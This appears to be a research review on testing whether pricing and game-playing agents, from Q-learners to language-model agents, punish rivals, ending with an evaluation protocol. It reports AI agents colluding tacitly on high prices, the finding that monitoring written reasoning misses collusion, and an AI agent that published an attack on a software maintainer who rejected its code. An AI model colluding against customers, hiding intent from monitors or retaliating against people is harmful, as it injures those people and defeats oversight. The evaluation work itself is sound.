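An agent that lowers its price after a rival's price cut may be punishing the rival, or it may be making an ordinary best reply, as a firm that cares only about today's profit would. The two agents may also have only one stable pattern of prices, which they return to after any disturbance, so the low prices are just a step in that return. Or the agent's output may be arbitrary, because nothing like the cut occurred in training.

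An agent's response is more likely to be arbitrary when the deviation is larger, because it saw fewer large deviations in training. If the rival's price in training varied around 100 with a standard deviation of 5, a cut of more than 20 would occur about once in 32,000 rounds, and a cut of more than 40 almost never. The agent's apparent threshold of 15 could therefore be the point beyond which it had little training experience. An evaluator can look for such cuts in the training log, or train several copies from different random seeds. If one copy responds to a cut of 20 by dropping its price to 60, another raises its price to 110 and a third does nothing, the response is probably arbitrary.

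An ordinary best reply is the easiest explanation to check, because its size can be calculated. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, Tran and Yu found that a firm maximising its current profit lowers its price by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit a rival cuts. Q-learners in the same market cut by 1.3 per unit, too much for a best reply. At the best-reply rates, the pricing agent would answer a cut of 20 by quoting between 91 and 94. Tran and Yu also test agents that count only the current period's profit. These agents have no reason to punish, so if they respond in the same way, the response needs an explanation other than retaliation.

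### An audit of 1,024 trained pairs

Kauê Lopes de Moraes and Rodrigo De Losso tested the remaining explanations in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the same 15-price market for 2 million steps each, froze them, and then ran controls. The pairs averaged 0.67 on a collusion index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

When one agent was forced to undercut for one round, the other agent's price fell in 1,013 pairs, on average from 1.78 to the competitive price of 1.47. In 98 per cent of pairs, both prices then returned to their earlier pattern.

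**Upward shocks.** When the researchers instead forced one agent up to the monopoly price, the other agent again cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51. An ordinary best reply can't explain the cut, because the best reply to a higher price in this market is a slightly higher price. Punishment can explain it, since a strategy may punish any departure from the expected path, including a price rise. *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (Epivent and Lambin, 2024) had already reported price wars after price rises, as well as agents that settled on outcomes worse than competition and penalised departures from those. Epivent and Lambin accept that punishment can take this form, but they point out that it makes the agents unlike human cartels.

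**Stable patterns and random policies.** Two frozen agents that remember one round can be in only 225 situations, and each situation leads to exactly one other. Prices must therefore end in a fixed point or a cycle, whatever disturbed them. In 914 pairs, all 225 situations led to the same one. Such a pair will return after any shock, so the return says little about why the other agent cut its price. For comparison, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random values:

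| | Trained pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Stable patterns per pair | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Share of situations leading to the main pattern | 99.3% | 77.5% |
| Forced deviations followed by an exact return | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average rounds until the return | 5.1 | 14.1 |

Random agents also returned seven times out of ten, so a return is only about 1.4 times as likely from a trained pair as from a random one. The speed of the return is better evidence that training shaped the response.

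Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this the pivotal step in their case against punishment, but a genuine punisher can also have a single stable pattern. Two agents could, for example, charge the monopoly price after any round in which their prices were equal, and the competitive price after any round in which they differed. They would reach the monopoly price within two rounds from any starting point, and would respond to a price rise exactly as they do to a cut. Their threat still deters undercutting because, in this market, the best one-round undercut from the monopoly price gains about 0.074, while the round of competitive pricing that follows costs 0.115, or 0.109 after discounting at 0.95. Deviating again during the price war only prolongs it. This pair would give the same results as the trained pairs in both controls.

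**Scripted opponents.** The researchers next replaced each agent's partner with nine scripted strategies, and the average index fell to 0.155. One script was a grim trigger that began by cooperating. Of the 2,048 agents, 1,577 undercut it within four rounds and never got back to cooperation. This is good evidence that threats don't deter these agents, but they could still make threats themselves. The result may also not be independent of the upward-shock results, because the script's cooperative price may differ from the one an agent had settled on with its own partner, and these agents tend to cut their price when they meet an unfamiliar one.

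Re-pairing the agents produced the largest change. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different training runs, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and prices were below the competitive level in 7.4 per cent of matches. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn had found the same drop in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022), with 20 prices instead of 15. Their pairs scored between 0.70 and 0.87 in training but priced competitively on average against agents from other runs. When the new opponent also had different costs, the index fell by 72 per cent on average.

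Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to each agent's policy overfitting to the habits of one partner. Pairs that settled on the same high price responded differently to the same forced cut, so an agent from one pair had no suitable reply to an agent from another. Differences in price can't be the main cause here, although two punishers enforcing different prices would also punish each other. In the 2026 audit, agents whose pairs had settled on the same price did almost as badly with each other, at 0.138.

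So the coordination is specific to the pair, and an evaluator who tests an agent only with its training partner learns little about how it will treat other agents. Each agent might still punish the partner it knows. High prices that persist with a new partner don't prove that an agent punishes. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained other agents that could see only their own last price, and these charged almost the same prices when paired with strangers as with their partners. Once its learning is frozen, such an agent can't respond to a rival's price cut, so a threat of retaliation can't be what keeps prices high.

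The collapse can also partly reverse if the agents keep learning. When Calvano and colleagues re-paired agents that were still learning, the extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 per cent of the monopoly gain, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

To test whether a table with 225 situations is large enough to hold a punishment rule, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two such rules by hand. The first charged the competitive price whenever the rival's last price was below a cut-off. The second started punishing in the same way but never stopped, because it used its own last price to track that punishment had begun. When a scripted rival undercut them for five rounds, the first rule punished for exactly five rounds and the second punished permanently, which showed that the table was large enough. Evaluators should also run punishers like these through every other control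 to find out which controls can detect them.

**The exact best response.** The last control asks how much a well-informed rival could gain. With one agent frozen, the other faces a decision problem that a computer can solve exactly:

V(s) = the largest value, over all prices p, of π(p, f(s)) + δV(p, f(s)).

Here s is the pair of prices from the last round, f(s) is the frozen agent's next price, π is the rival's profit for the round, and V is the value of playing as well as possible from then on. The calculation includes the frozen agent's reactions, so the solution can exploit them.

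The one-round undercut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92 per cent. On average it gained 0.035 at once and lost 0.208 afterwards. But the best plan of any length gained 17.5 per cent on average, and up to 93.7 per cent. Both agents were already playing their best response in only one pair. The researchers also trained five pairs until they met Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, and the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent on average.

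If the agents have no readable table, an evaluator can freeze one and retrain the other against it. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reports that a retrained algorithm learned to exploit its frozen rival's collusive strategy with a plan more complex than a single undercut.

The best-response result is the strongest part of the audit, but it is evidence about whether retaliation deters a rival rather than whether the agent retaliates. An agent can retaliate reliably and still be easy to exploit. For example, the pricing agent's price war can make a cut of 20 unprofitable, but the agent never responds to a cut of 15. If that smaller cut gains the rival 20 a round, repeating it forever is worth 200 at a discount factor of 0.9. The trained Q-learners almost certainly retaliate too, because an agent that lowers its price takes customers from the deviator. The audit shows that, in nearly every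 pair, this retaliation does not make the high price safe from a competent rival.

### Why off-path behaviour stays untrained

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute their results to the decline in exploration during training. Early on, the agents try prices at random and visit most situations. Later, they spend almost all their time near their usual prices, and the entries for other situations in each agent's table keep their starting values or reflect only a few visits.

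Under the exploration schedule that Eschenbaum and colleagues used, after a million rounds each agent picks a random price 1.8 per cent of the time, so both do so together in about one round in 3,000. Any particular pair of random prices comes up about once in 670,000 rounds, and each time it does, an agent updates its estimate for only one of its possible replies. The pair came up more often in earlier rounds, but each agent was then learning about a rival that still priced mostly at random.

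This account implies that coordination should weaken as the list of prices grows, because the same amount of exploration has to cover more situations. A table has 3,375 entries with 15 prices, but with 200 it has 8 million, four times the number of training steps. The average index did fall, from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200.

The last two figures may have a simpler explanation. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculate in *Artificial Collusion* that the best price against a rival who prices at random is about 1.58, which is 0.24 on the collusion index. So on the finest grids, the agents may have learned little more than how to price against a random rival. If so, an index of about 0.24 in this market is not evidence of coordination.

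The same calculation helps interpret the price drops. Calvano and colleagues set the starting values in their tables as if the rival chose prices at random, so an agent that had learned nothing about a situation would charge about 1.58. That is a price cut for an agent that usually charges 1.78, and copies trained from different seeds would all make it, so agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than disagreement. In the audit, however, agents charged an average of 1.47 after a cut and 1.51 after a rise. Both are below 1.58, so training probably had some effect on the first response, even if it left much of the table unchanged.

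Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the finished pairs are in a self-confirming equilibrium, in Levine and Fudenberg's sense. Neither agent tries the kind of undercutting that would be profitable, so neither learns that it would be. The lock-in that Chica and colleagues analyse works in the same way. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion*, also attribute high prices to insufficient learning. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza describe a different mechanism, in which the two algorithms' estimates become statistically linked and lead both to profitable actions at the same time. In all of these accounts, prices can stay high without a threat of retaliation.

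### Genuine or spurious collusion

Economists call these cases genuine and spurious collusion. Collusion is genuine if agents use rewards and punishments to keep prices high, and spurious if prices are high because the agents haven't discovered that undercutting is profitable. In *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) argue that Q-learners that explore at random learn the genuine kind. In *Algorithmic collusion* (2023), the same team accept that algorithms sometimes reach high prices even where collusion is impossible by design, and they examine how the rate and manner of exploration determine which kind appears.

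Den Boer and colleagues object that the familiar drop and return in prices can come from strategies that aren't an equilibrium. In their example, two firms, A and B, each choose between a high price (cooperating) and a low one (defecting). Both cooperate unless A was the only one to defect in the previous round, in which case both defect. If an evaluator forces A to defect once, both firms defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. A loses from this whenever its discount factor is above about 0.27, so the pair passes the usual test. But B could defect in every round and A would never respond.

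The example is a good reason to force each agent to deviate in turn, which would expose A immediately. It is a weaker reason not to call B's response punishment, because B makes A's defection unprofitable. Den Boer and colleagues ask whether the pair is in equilibrium, while an evaluator may want to know what one agent does.

With only two prices, they could also classify every strategy the agents learned. In 1,000 runs, 41 per cent of pairs ended with both firms playing win-stay, lose-shift, and 2.4 per cent with both playing grim trigger. Another 3.6 per cent always competed, and 53 per cent were not in equilibrium. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) likewise reports that its most successful Q-learners played win-stay, lose-shift. So Q-learning can produce genuine punishment in simple markets, though not reliably. With 15 prices, the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits,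 so nobody can list them all. The best-response calculation avoids this problem by checking only the pair that training produced.

Frick reports reward and punishment in every run of neural-network agents that reached equilibrium. But Frick counted a run as reaching equilibrium only if undercutting for one round was unprofitable, which was true of 36 per cent of the tested deviations. The claim therefore covers only runs that had already passed a test of deterrence. Frick also found punishment in about a fifth of the runs that failed the test, but it was too weak to deter undercutting.

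An undercut can be unprofitable without any punishment, as Frick's figures suggest. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41 per cent of the deviations were unprofitable, a larger share than at the end of training. A firm at the competitive price has nothing to gain from undercutting, even if its rival does not respond. The gains and losses were also tiny, with the middle half of the results at the end of training ranging from a loss of 0.0017 per cent to a gain of 0.017 per cent.

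Frick's better evidence is the price paths, which show the other agent cutting its price in the individual runs that passed as well as on average. The run that Frick mapped in detail also had two resting points, so a single stable pattern can't explain its response to a large cut. The learning method also matters, since Frick mentions that PPO agents in the same market quickly earned more than 80 per cent of the extra profit from monopoly pricing by charging high prices unconditionally.

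Much of the disagreement arises because studies test different things. Calvano and colleagues, Frick and the 2026 audit all tested whether a one-round undercut pays, and their results for tabular Q-learners are similar. The undercut lost money in more than 95 per cent of cases in the original experiment and in 92 per cent of pairs in the audit. Re-pairing tests whether coordination carries over to new partners, and the exact best response tests whether any plan could beat the partner. An agent can pass the undercut test and fail both of the others.

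There may be one real conflict. Calvano and colleagues reported that the agents played best responses to each other on-path in about half of their sessions, whereas the audit found this in one of 1,024 pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso attribute the gap to the earlier check, which, as they read it, allowed only a one-step improvement, while theirs allowed a plan that leaves the usual path and keeps deviating. If the earlier check did allow longer plans, the results are incompatible, and they trained only five pairs under the original stopping rule, which is too few to settle the matter.

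### What the distinction changes in law

Competition law mainly prohibits agreements, and pricing agents that never communicate don't make one. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed instead prohibiting pricing algorithms that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for departing from those prices. A court can't observe a manager's strategy directly, but an expert can examine an algorithm's strategy by reading its code, or by feeding it prices and recording its responses.

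The audit shows that a court's findings would depend heavily on its choice of test. A court that looked for a price cut that made a one-round deviation unprofitable would find against about nine pairs in ten, while one that required the punishment to make every possible deviation unprofitable would clear almost all of them. Customers would pay the same prices either way. A prohibition of this kind would therefore have to specify which deviations count, and against which partners. It would also have to address firms whose algorithms coordinate only with each other, since neither algorithm shows the behaviour alone.

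A simpler ban on using rivals' past prices might not work, because *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* reports that algorithms can learn to punish themselves. Eschenbaum and colleagues propose that authorities watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms. In the *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues see little reason yet for suspicion, except where firms use software to carry out a cartel agreement or write it with collusive intent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso find that separating the pair breaks up coordination between agents that have stopped learning, but agents that keep learning may rebuild it.

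A response can harm the partner without being a threat. Suppose a software fault makes the rival quote 40, a price that never came up in the pricing agent's training, and the agent responds by charging 60 for ten rounds. The rival loses as much as it would in a deliberate price war, and it could not have avoided the loss by learning the agent's strategy, because the response did not come from a strategy. Arbitrary responses can also harm partners who did nothing to provoke them, as when the audited agents cut their prices after a rival raised its own. An evaluator should therefore report the damage even when its cause is unclear.

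The table sets out what each explanation predicts and how far each control can take the evaluator.

| Control | Punishment | Ordinary best reply | Single stable pattern | Arbitrary output | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the response with a calculated best reply | Often a larger cut | A cut of the calculated size | Any size | Any size | A much larger cut rules out an ordinary best reply |
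| Force a price rise | A cut or no response | A small rise | Any route back | Anything | A cut rules out an ordinary best reply, but not punishment |
| Follow prices from every starting point | One stable pattern or several | One, at the competitive price | Exactly one | Usually several | If there is only one, the return is not evidence of punishment |
| Compare with random policies | A difference | A difference | A difference | Little difference | A difference shows that training shaped the response, but not why |
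| Play a scripted punisher | No firm prediction | Undercutting | No firm prediction | Anything | Whether threats deter the agent, not whether it makes them |
| Re-pair with strangers | High prices only if the two rules are compatible | Competitive prices | Usually a collapse | Usually a collapse | After a collapse, results from the training pair do not carry over |
| Run a hand-built punisher | The control should detect it | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | If the control misses it, a clean result means little |
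| Compute the exact best response | No plan gains, if deterrence is complete | Some plan usually gains | No firm prediction | Some plan usually gains | A gain shows incomplete deterrence, not the absence of retaliation |
| Retrain with different seeds | Most copies hurt the deviator | The same small cut | Different routes back | Different responses, unless starting values dominate | Disagreement suggests an accident; agreement is weaker evidence of learning |

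## Testing agents built on language models

Unlike a Q-learner, which stores its retaliation rule in a table, a language-model agent works out each move from its input text, which includes its instructions, a record of earlier rounds and often some of its own notes. Any change to that text can change how the agent responds to a betrayal, so an evaluator who tests the same model with a different prompt may measure a different retaliation threshold. Evaluators can also use this dependence on text to restore an agent by supplying the same text again, or to test how it responds to a history that never took place.

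### What the prisoner's dilemma has shown

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play prisoner's dilemmas that it knew would last ten rounds. One scripted partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 looked like a grim trigger, never cooperating with that partner again even when the researchers reordered or renamed the options or changed the currency of the payoffs. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it resumed cooperating in round 3.

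It is doubtful whether the original response was punishment. In another version, the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and then always cooperate. GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most points against such a partner. After a betrayal, an agent that defects to exploit a harmless partner makes the same moves as one that defects to punish it.

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 each play 100-round games against partners that defected at random with a fixed probability, rather than betraying the model just once. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving as long as the partner defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 almost always cooperated with a partner that never defected, but cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time with every other partner.

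Different rules could produce the apparent threshold of 30 per cent. The models saw only the last ten rounds. Suppose an agent defects whenever those rounds contain four or more defections by its partner. It would cooperate in 88 per cent of rounds with a partner that defects 20 per cent of the time, and in 65, 38 and 17 per cent of rounds at defection rates of 30, 40 and 50 per cent. Its cooperation would fall to half at a defection rate of about 35 per cent, and Llama 2's cooperation fell fastest between 30 and 40 per cent. An agent that became a little less cooperative with each defection on record could produce a similar curve. To tell these rules apart, an evaluator could write ten-round histories with three and four defections and compare the agent's next moves.

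Llama 3's average is also hard to interpret because it mostly reflects rounds long after the first defection. A grim trigger facing a partner that defects 10 per cent of the time meets its first defection in round 10 on average, so it cooperates in only about a tenth of a 100-round game.

The largest comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, most of them ten rounds long. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated after their partner had cooperated or defected in the previous round, across all ten cooperation games.

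| Model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Most of these models clearly respond to what their partner does. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and compares them to a grim trigger because they so rarely cooperate after a defection. The last column can't support this comparison, because tit-for-tat would also score zero there. Grim trigger and tit-for-tat differ only once the partner is cooperating again, and those rounds count towards the middle column.

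In a ten-round game where the partner defects only in round 4, tit-for-tat cooperates after the partner's cooperative moves eight times out of eight, and a grim trigger does so three times out of eight. A tit-for-tat player that also defects in the final round, as the Gemini 3 models tend to, scores seven out of eight, or 87.5 per cent, which is close to Gemini 3 Flash's 83.6 per cent. But the published figures pool many games and partners, so they don't establish that the model plays tit-for-tat either. The labels are also inconsistent, because Affonso counts GPT-4.1 among the reciprocators even though it forgives less often than Gemini 3 Pro.

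The comparison between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash is also weakened by differences in how they were tested. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of nine frontier models that played only scripted strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent. Gemini 3 Flash was in a group of 16 that also played one another, with five trials per combination. The difference between 4.5 and 0.3 per cent could therefore be partly due to the different opponents.

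None of these experiments measures how large a betrayal has to be to trigger retaliation, because every defection is the same size and a forgiveness rate is an average over whichever betrayals occurred. A language-model version of the pricing agent could forgive every betrayal in such data and still start a price war after a price cut of 16.

### A betrayal with a size

In a game where players choose quantities, a partner can cheat by a little or a lot. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two Gemini agents choose how much to produce. Each agent earned its own output times (15 − total output). Selfish play leads both to produce 5, for a profit of 25 each. The agents gradually cut their output to 3.75 each, which earns each of them 28.1.

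In round 6, the researchers forced one agent to raise its output to 5.625, the most profitable single betrayal, and the other agent raised its output to 5. When the researchers then forced the first agent to cut its output to 2.5, as a kind of apology, the other agent returned to 3.75.

Most of this retaliation could be ordinary self-interest. With the two outputs taken together, as in the paper's equations, the response lowered the cheater's profit from 31.6 to 24.6, a loss of 7.0. The most profitable one-round reply to an output of 5.625 is about 4.7, which alone would have cost the cheater 5.3. The other 1.7, about a quarter of the loss, might be punishment.

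Yao and colleagues attribute the episode to a collapse of trust and an aversion to unequal outputs. But they estimate two weights, θ on the partner's profit and γ on inequality, from only one equation per round. In the round of retaliation, that equation reduces to γ = 1 + 9θ. Their solution is θ = 0 and γ = 1, but θ = 0.5 and γ = 5.5 fits just as well, so the data don't show that trust had collapsed.

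The experiment also included only one size of betrayal and no run in which the cheater returned to 3.75 without apologizing. It is therefore unclear whether the agent would have responded to a smaller betrayal, or whether it needed the apology. The prompt could also matter. In the other game that Yao and colleagues studied, the sample prompt for cooperative play includes an instruction to punish an opponent that exploits the agent, so an agent that retaliates under such a prompt is following its designer's rule.

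### Forced price cuts

Tran and Yu forced language-model agents to cut their prices and measured what the rival did next. They used the market from Calvano and colleagues' experiment, in which each unit costs 1, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. In their own prompt, they asked the agent to maximise its total profit and did not mention competition, collusion or punishment. For some models, including GPT-5.2, they used a prompt from an earlier study by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*.

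Each response has to be compared with an ordinary best reply, which also follows part of a cut. These are the responses to a cut of 10 per cent under the earlier study's prompt:

| Agent | Share of the cut that the rival followed | Share that a best reply would follow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 101% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2, told that only the current round counts | 45% | 40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42% | 40% |
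| gpt-oss-20b | 23% | 41% |

Only GPT-5.2 retaliated clearly more strongly than a best reply would. Its retaliation didn't reliably produce high prices, since only two of its eight sessions settled at cartel-like prices and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

Tran and Yu then rebuilt the two cartel-like sessions from their saved prices and notes, and forced six more cuts in each. The rival matched every one in full. In one of these sessions they kept the history and the notes, including a written plan to match price cuts, but changed the sentence stating the agent's objective so that only the current round counted. The rival then lowered its price by 40 per cent of the size of the cuts, about the same as a best reply, so it was no longer retaliating.

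The forced price cuts cost the deviator about as much against the short-sighted rival as against the rival that matched them, partly because the deviator's own later prices also changed. An evaluator therefore could not have distinguished the two rivals by the deviator's losses alone.

In the trading game, where agents buy and sell an asset on private information, no model retaliated unless the researchers told it to. GPT-5.5, the newest model in the study, traded at about the competitive level and did not respond to a rival's forced deviation. This is weak evidence of tolerance because the model was shown only the total volume of orders, which makes a single rival's deviation hard to detect. There was better evidence from tests in which agents could see each other's orders, and there was no significant response in any of the 24.

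### Thresholds that training produced

Tran and Yu also trained small language models in the pricing market. Their main method runs several sessions at once and raises the probability of moves that earned more than the group's average. What the agents learned depended on their training partner. The table shows what happened when they paired trained agents with copies of themselves and forced one copy to cut its price by 10 per cent. Gains are in units of one round's competitive profit, and the figures come from the first training run of each kind.

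| Training partner | Usual price | Share of the cut that the other copy followed | Deviator's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 0% | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 0% | +0.39 |
| A rival that cheats | 2.00 | 100% | −0.18 |

In normal play, the last two pairs both charge 2.00 in nearly every round and earn about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so an evaluator could not tell them apart from a log of their prices. But when one agent cuts its price, one pair ignores the cut and the other matches it in full.

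The agent trained against tit-for-tat had learned that its own cuts did not benefit it. Because tit-for-tat never cuts first, the agent never learned how to respond to an opponent that does.

The cheating rival charged the monopoly price in about half of all rounds and cut it by 10 to 25 per cent in the rest. The agent learned to copy its rival's last price, which earned more immediately but did nothing to stop the cheating. A costlier price war would have stopped the cheating for ten rounds and earned more overall, but in each of nine training runs the agents tried one only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat. So the retaliation in the third row is a by-product of learning to exploit a cheat. It was also fragile, because a 10 per cent cut lost money in only four of the nine runs, and in two of those only narrowly.

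The test can identify which agent in a mixed pair retaliates. Tran and Yu matched an agent trained against the cheating rival with one trained against tit-for-tat, and both still charged 2.00. The agent trained against the cheating rival matched its partner's price cut, while the other agent ignored one. Differences like this can weaken collusion, an effect that Tran and Yu say Keppo and colleagues (2026) also found among language-model agents.

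Varying the size of the cut gives the response curves that the prisoner's dilemma can't. These are the deviator's gains in three pairs:

| Pair | 2% cut | 5% cut | 10% cut | 20% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against the cheating rival | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.06 | −1.22 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, trained against the cheating rival | −0.02 | −0.63 | −0.88 | −1.21 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, with price wars forced into its training | −0.35 | −0.82 | −1.77 | −2.63 |

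The pair in the first row matches a cut of 2 per cent as fully as a larger one. The gain turns into a loss, and matching begins to deter, only at a cut of about 10 per cent. An evaluator could easily mistake that point for the retaliation threshold, which is much lower.

The Llama pair has a retaliation threshold. In most sessions its copies settle at a price of about 1.89. They ignore a cut of 2 per cent but respond to larger ones. After a cut of 10 per cent, they drop to about 1.59, the price they had learned to charge after a rival cheated. On the pricing agent's scale, the threshold is between 2 and 5. Nobody wrote it into the agent or rewarded it directly. The copies also drop to 1.59 after a price rise of 10 per cent, so the trigger seems to be any large enough move away from the usual price. This was one of four Llama runs against the cheating rival, and the others behaved differently.

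For the third row, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the agent's answers to a cheat with a price war and trained the agent as if it had chosen the war itself. In every run with this treatment, the agent learned to start price wars, but the conditions that triggered them varied. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, came close to the pricing agent's rule in one of its runs. When one copy of the model cut its price by 10 per cent, the other only matched it, so the cut was profitable. When the cut was about 16 per cent, the other copy lowered its price by nearly twice as much, and the deviator lost heavily. An evaluator who tested only the 10 per cent cut would have reported price matching and missed the price war.

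Other triggers depended on details that an evaluator might not think to vary:

- In one run, a cut of 20 per cent started a war if both firms had been charging the monopoly price of about 1.92. At 2.00, where the pair normally settled, the other copy only matched the same cut.
- In another, a cut of 20 per cent started a war in round 3 but not in round 51. Training sessions had lasted 16 rounds, and the prompt displayed the round number.

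Behaviour during training did not predict these differences. One agent trained against the cheating rival set prices, responded to cheating and earned profits like the others. When Tran and Yu paired it with a copy of itself, the two began cutting prices in the second round and ended in a price war, with prices below cost.

### What an agent's reasoning reveals

Language-model agents often write down their reasoning before they act, so an evaluator could look there for threats. In the earlier pricing study, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer relied partly on such text. They found that GPT-4 agents wrote about avoiding price wars, and they restarted agents with implanted plans, including a fear of price wars, to see whether such thoughts affected prices. Changing the plan and observing the result gives better evidence than reading the text alone. But the experiment shows how an agent sets prices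 when it fears retaliation, and an agent that fears a price war may not be willing to start one.

The same study also looked for punishment in ordinary play, by measuring how strongly an agent's price followed its rival's price in the previous round. Tran and Yu repeated the measurement with a gpt-oss-20b agent told to care only about the current round. This agent had no reason to punish anyone, yet the measured effect was about twice as large as for GPT-4.

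Threats in an agent's text are also poor predictors of retaliation. In Tran and Yu's experiments, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses, and it did retaliate. Some of the open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent of responses but never retaliated. Six of the 40 final plans that gpt-oss-20b agents wrote contained a rule for matching a rival's lower price, but in the forced tests these agents responded to price cuts by lowering their own prices less than a best reply would.

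A keyword search is even worse. Across 382,700 notes and reasoning traces from traders that had no instruction to punish, the word "punish" appeared 48 times, always in reference to the market moving against a trader's order. When Tran and Yu let some traders message each other, most of the Qwen3-8B traders' messages proposed acting together, but none threatened a rival, and none of these traders responded to a deviation.

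An agent can also retaliate without writing about it. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model as it played the prisoner's dilemma, using a technique that reads the model's internal activity and lists the words it is close to producing. In one round, words such as "exploit" appeared on the list 605 tokens before the model wrote anything about exploitation. Many concepts the technique detected never appeared in the written reasoning for that round.

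This internal signal is also a weak detector of threats. Tirapongprasert and colleagues divided each reasoning trace into 40 parts and counted how many contained words related to punishment. The share was 70 per cent against tit-for-tat, which does punish, 59 per cent against a partner that always cooperated, and 74 per cent against a partner that moved at random. The signal seems to reflect uncertainty about the partner as much as any prospect of punishment.

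Their results suggest another source of apparent retaliation. The model often correctly identified its partner's strategy as tit-for-tat, then abandoned that conclusion as it kept reasoning. In 95 per cent of the rounds against tit-for-tat that ended with the wrong answer, the right one had appeared earlier in the trace. The model's average probability of cooperating, which is the best move against tit-for-tat, was 71 per cent before it began to reason and 35 per cent afterwards. As mutual defections filled the ten-round record, it increasingly mistook its partner for one that always defects. A model like this has no fixed retaliation threshold, because its response depends on where a long and partly random chain of reasoning ends.

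Tran and Yu cite Lee and Park (2026) as showing that monitoring agents' written reasoning misses collusion. That reasoning is still useful for choosing what to test. One GPT-5.2 agent had settled at a price of 2.56 and kept a written plan that amounts to a retaliation threshold. If its rival went below 2.55, it would match the rival's price exactly, then return to 2.56 after the rival charged 2.55 or more for two consecutive rounds. An evaluator who reads this plan should test prices of 2.55 and 2.54. A standard cut of 10 per cent could confirm that the agent retaliates, but it could not locate a threshold one cent below the agent's price.

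### The attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had frustrated its task by rejecting its code. An evaluation that only lets an agent cooperate or defect could not have produced this behavior, because it gives the agent no way to publish anything.

A single case shows that such a response can happen, but not how often it happens or whether a milder rejection would have led to the same result. Without a matching run in which the maintainer accepted the code, it also can't prove that the rejection caused the response. If the operator told the agent to fight back when people stood in its way, as Yao and colleagues' sample prompt does, the retaliation came from the instructions. If the operator asked only for useful code, the response is better evidence about the model.

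An evaluator could rebuild the agent in a closed copy of the project, with the same model, instructions, memory and tools. The maintainer would accept the agent's code in some runs and ask for changes, reject it politely or reject it curtly in others. The evaluator would then compare everything the agent did afterwards across the runs, including posts and messages, and repeat the test without the operator's instructions.

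### A protocol for language-model agents

Suppose the pricing agent is a language model that sees the last ten rounds and keeps notes. The evaluator first records everything that could affect the agent's next move, including the exact model version, the full prompt, the notes and the sampling settings. The evaluator then runs forced-deviation tests, each starting from a saved state and using a scripted rival.

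Matched copies are less exact when the model runs on a provider's servers. In Tran and Yu's checks, two copies with no deviation in either gave the same answer in 94 to 98 per cent of calls when the researchers ran the model themselves, but in only 23 to 45 per cent when they used OpenAI's service. The evaluator should therefore measure how much undisturbed copies differ and repeat each test more times.

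The search begins with the size of the cut. Trying cuts of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 40 and then narrowing the gap between 10 and 20 takes nine sizes in all, and finds that the agent tolerates a cut of 15 and retaliates against 16. The evaluator should also test on either side of any number in the agent's notes. The two sizes at the threshold then go into each of these conditions, one change at a time:

| What to change | Usual setting | Other settings to try |
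|---|---|---|
| Stated horizon | 50 rounds left | 12 rounds left; no number given |
| Memory | Last 10 rounds, with notes | Last 5 rounds; last 20 rounds; no notes |
| Instructions and persona | As deployed | A persona that never retaliates; a warning that rivals make mistakes; only the current round counts |
| Wording | As deployed | Three paraphrases, with the options in a different order |
| Units and stakes | Normal prices and sales | All prices and costs multiplied by ten; double the sales |

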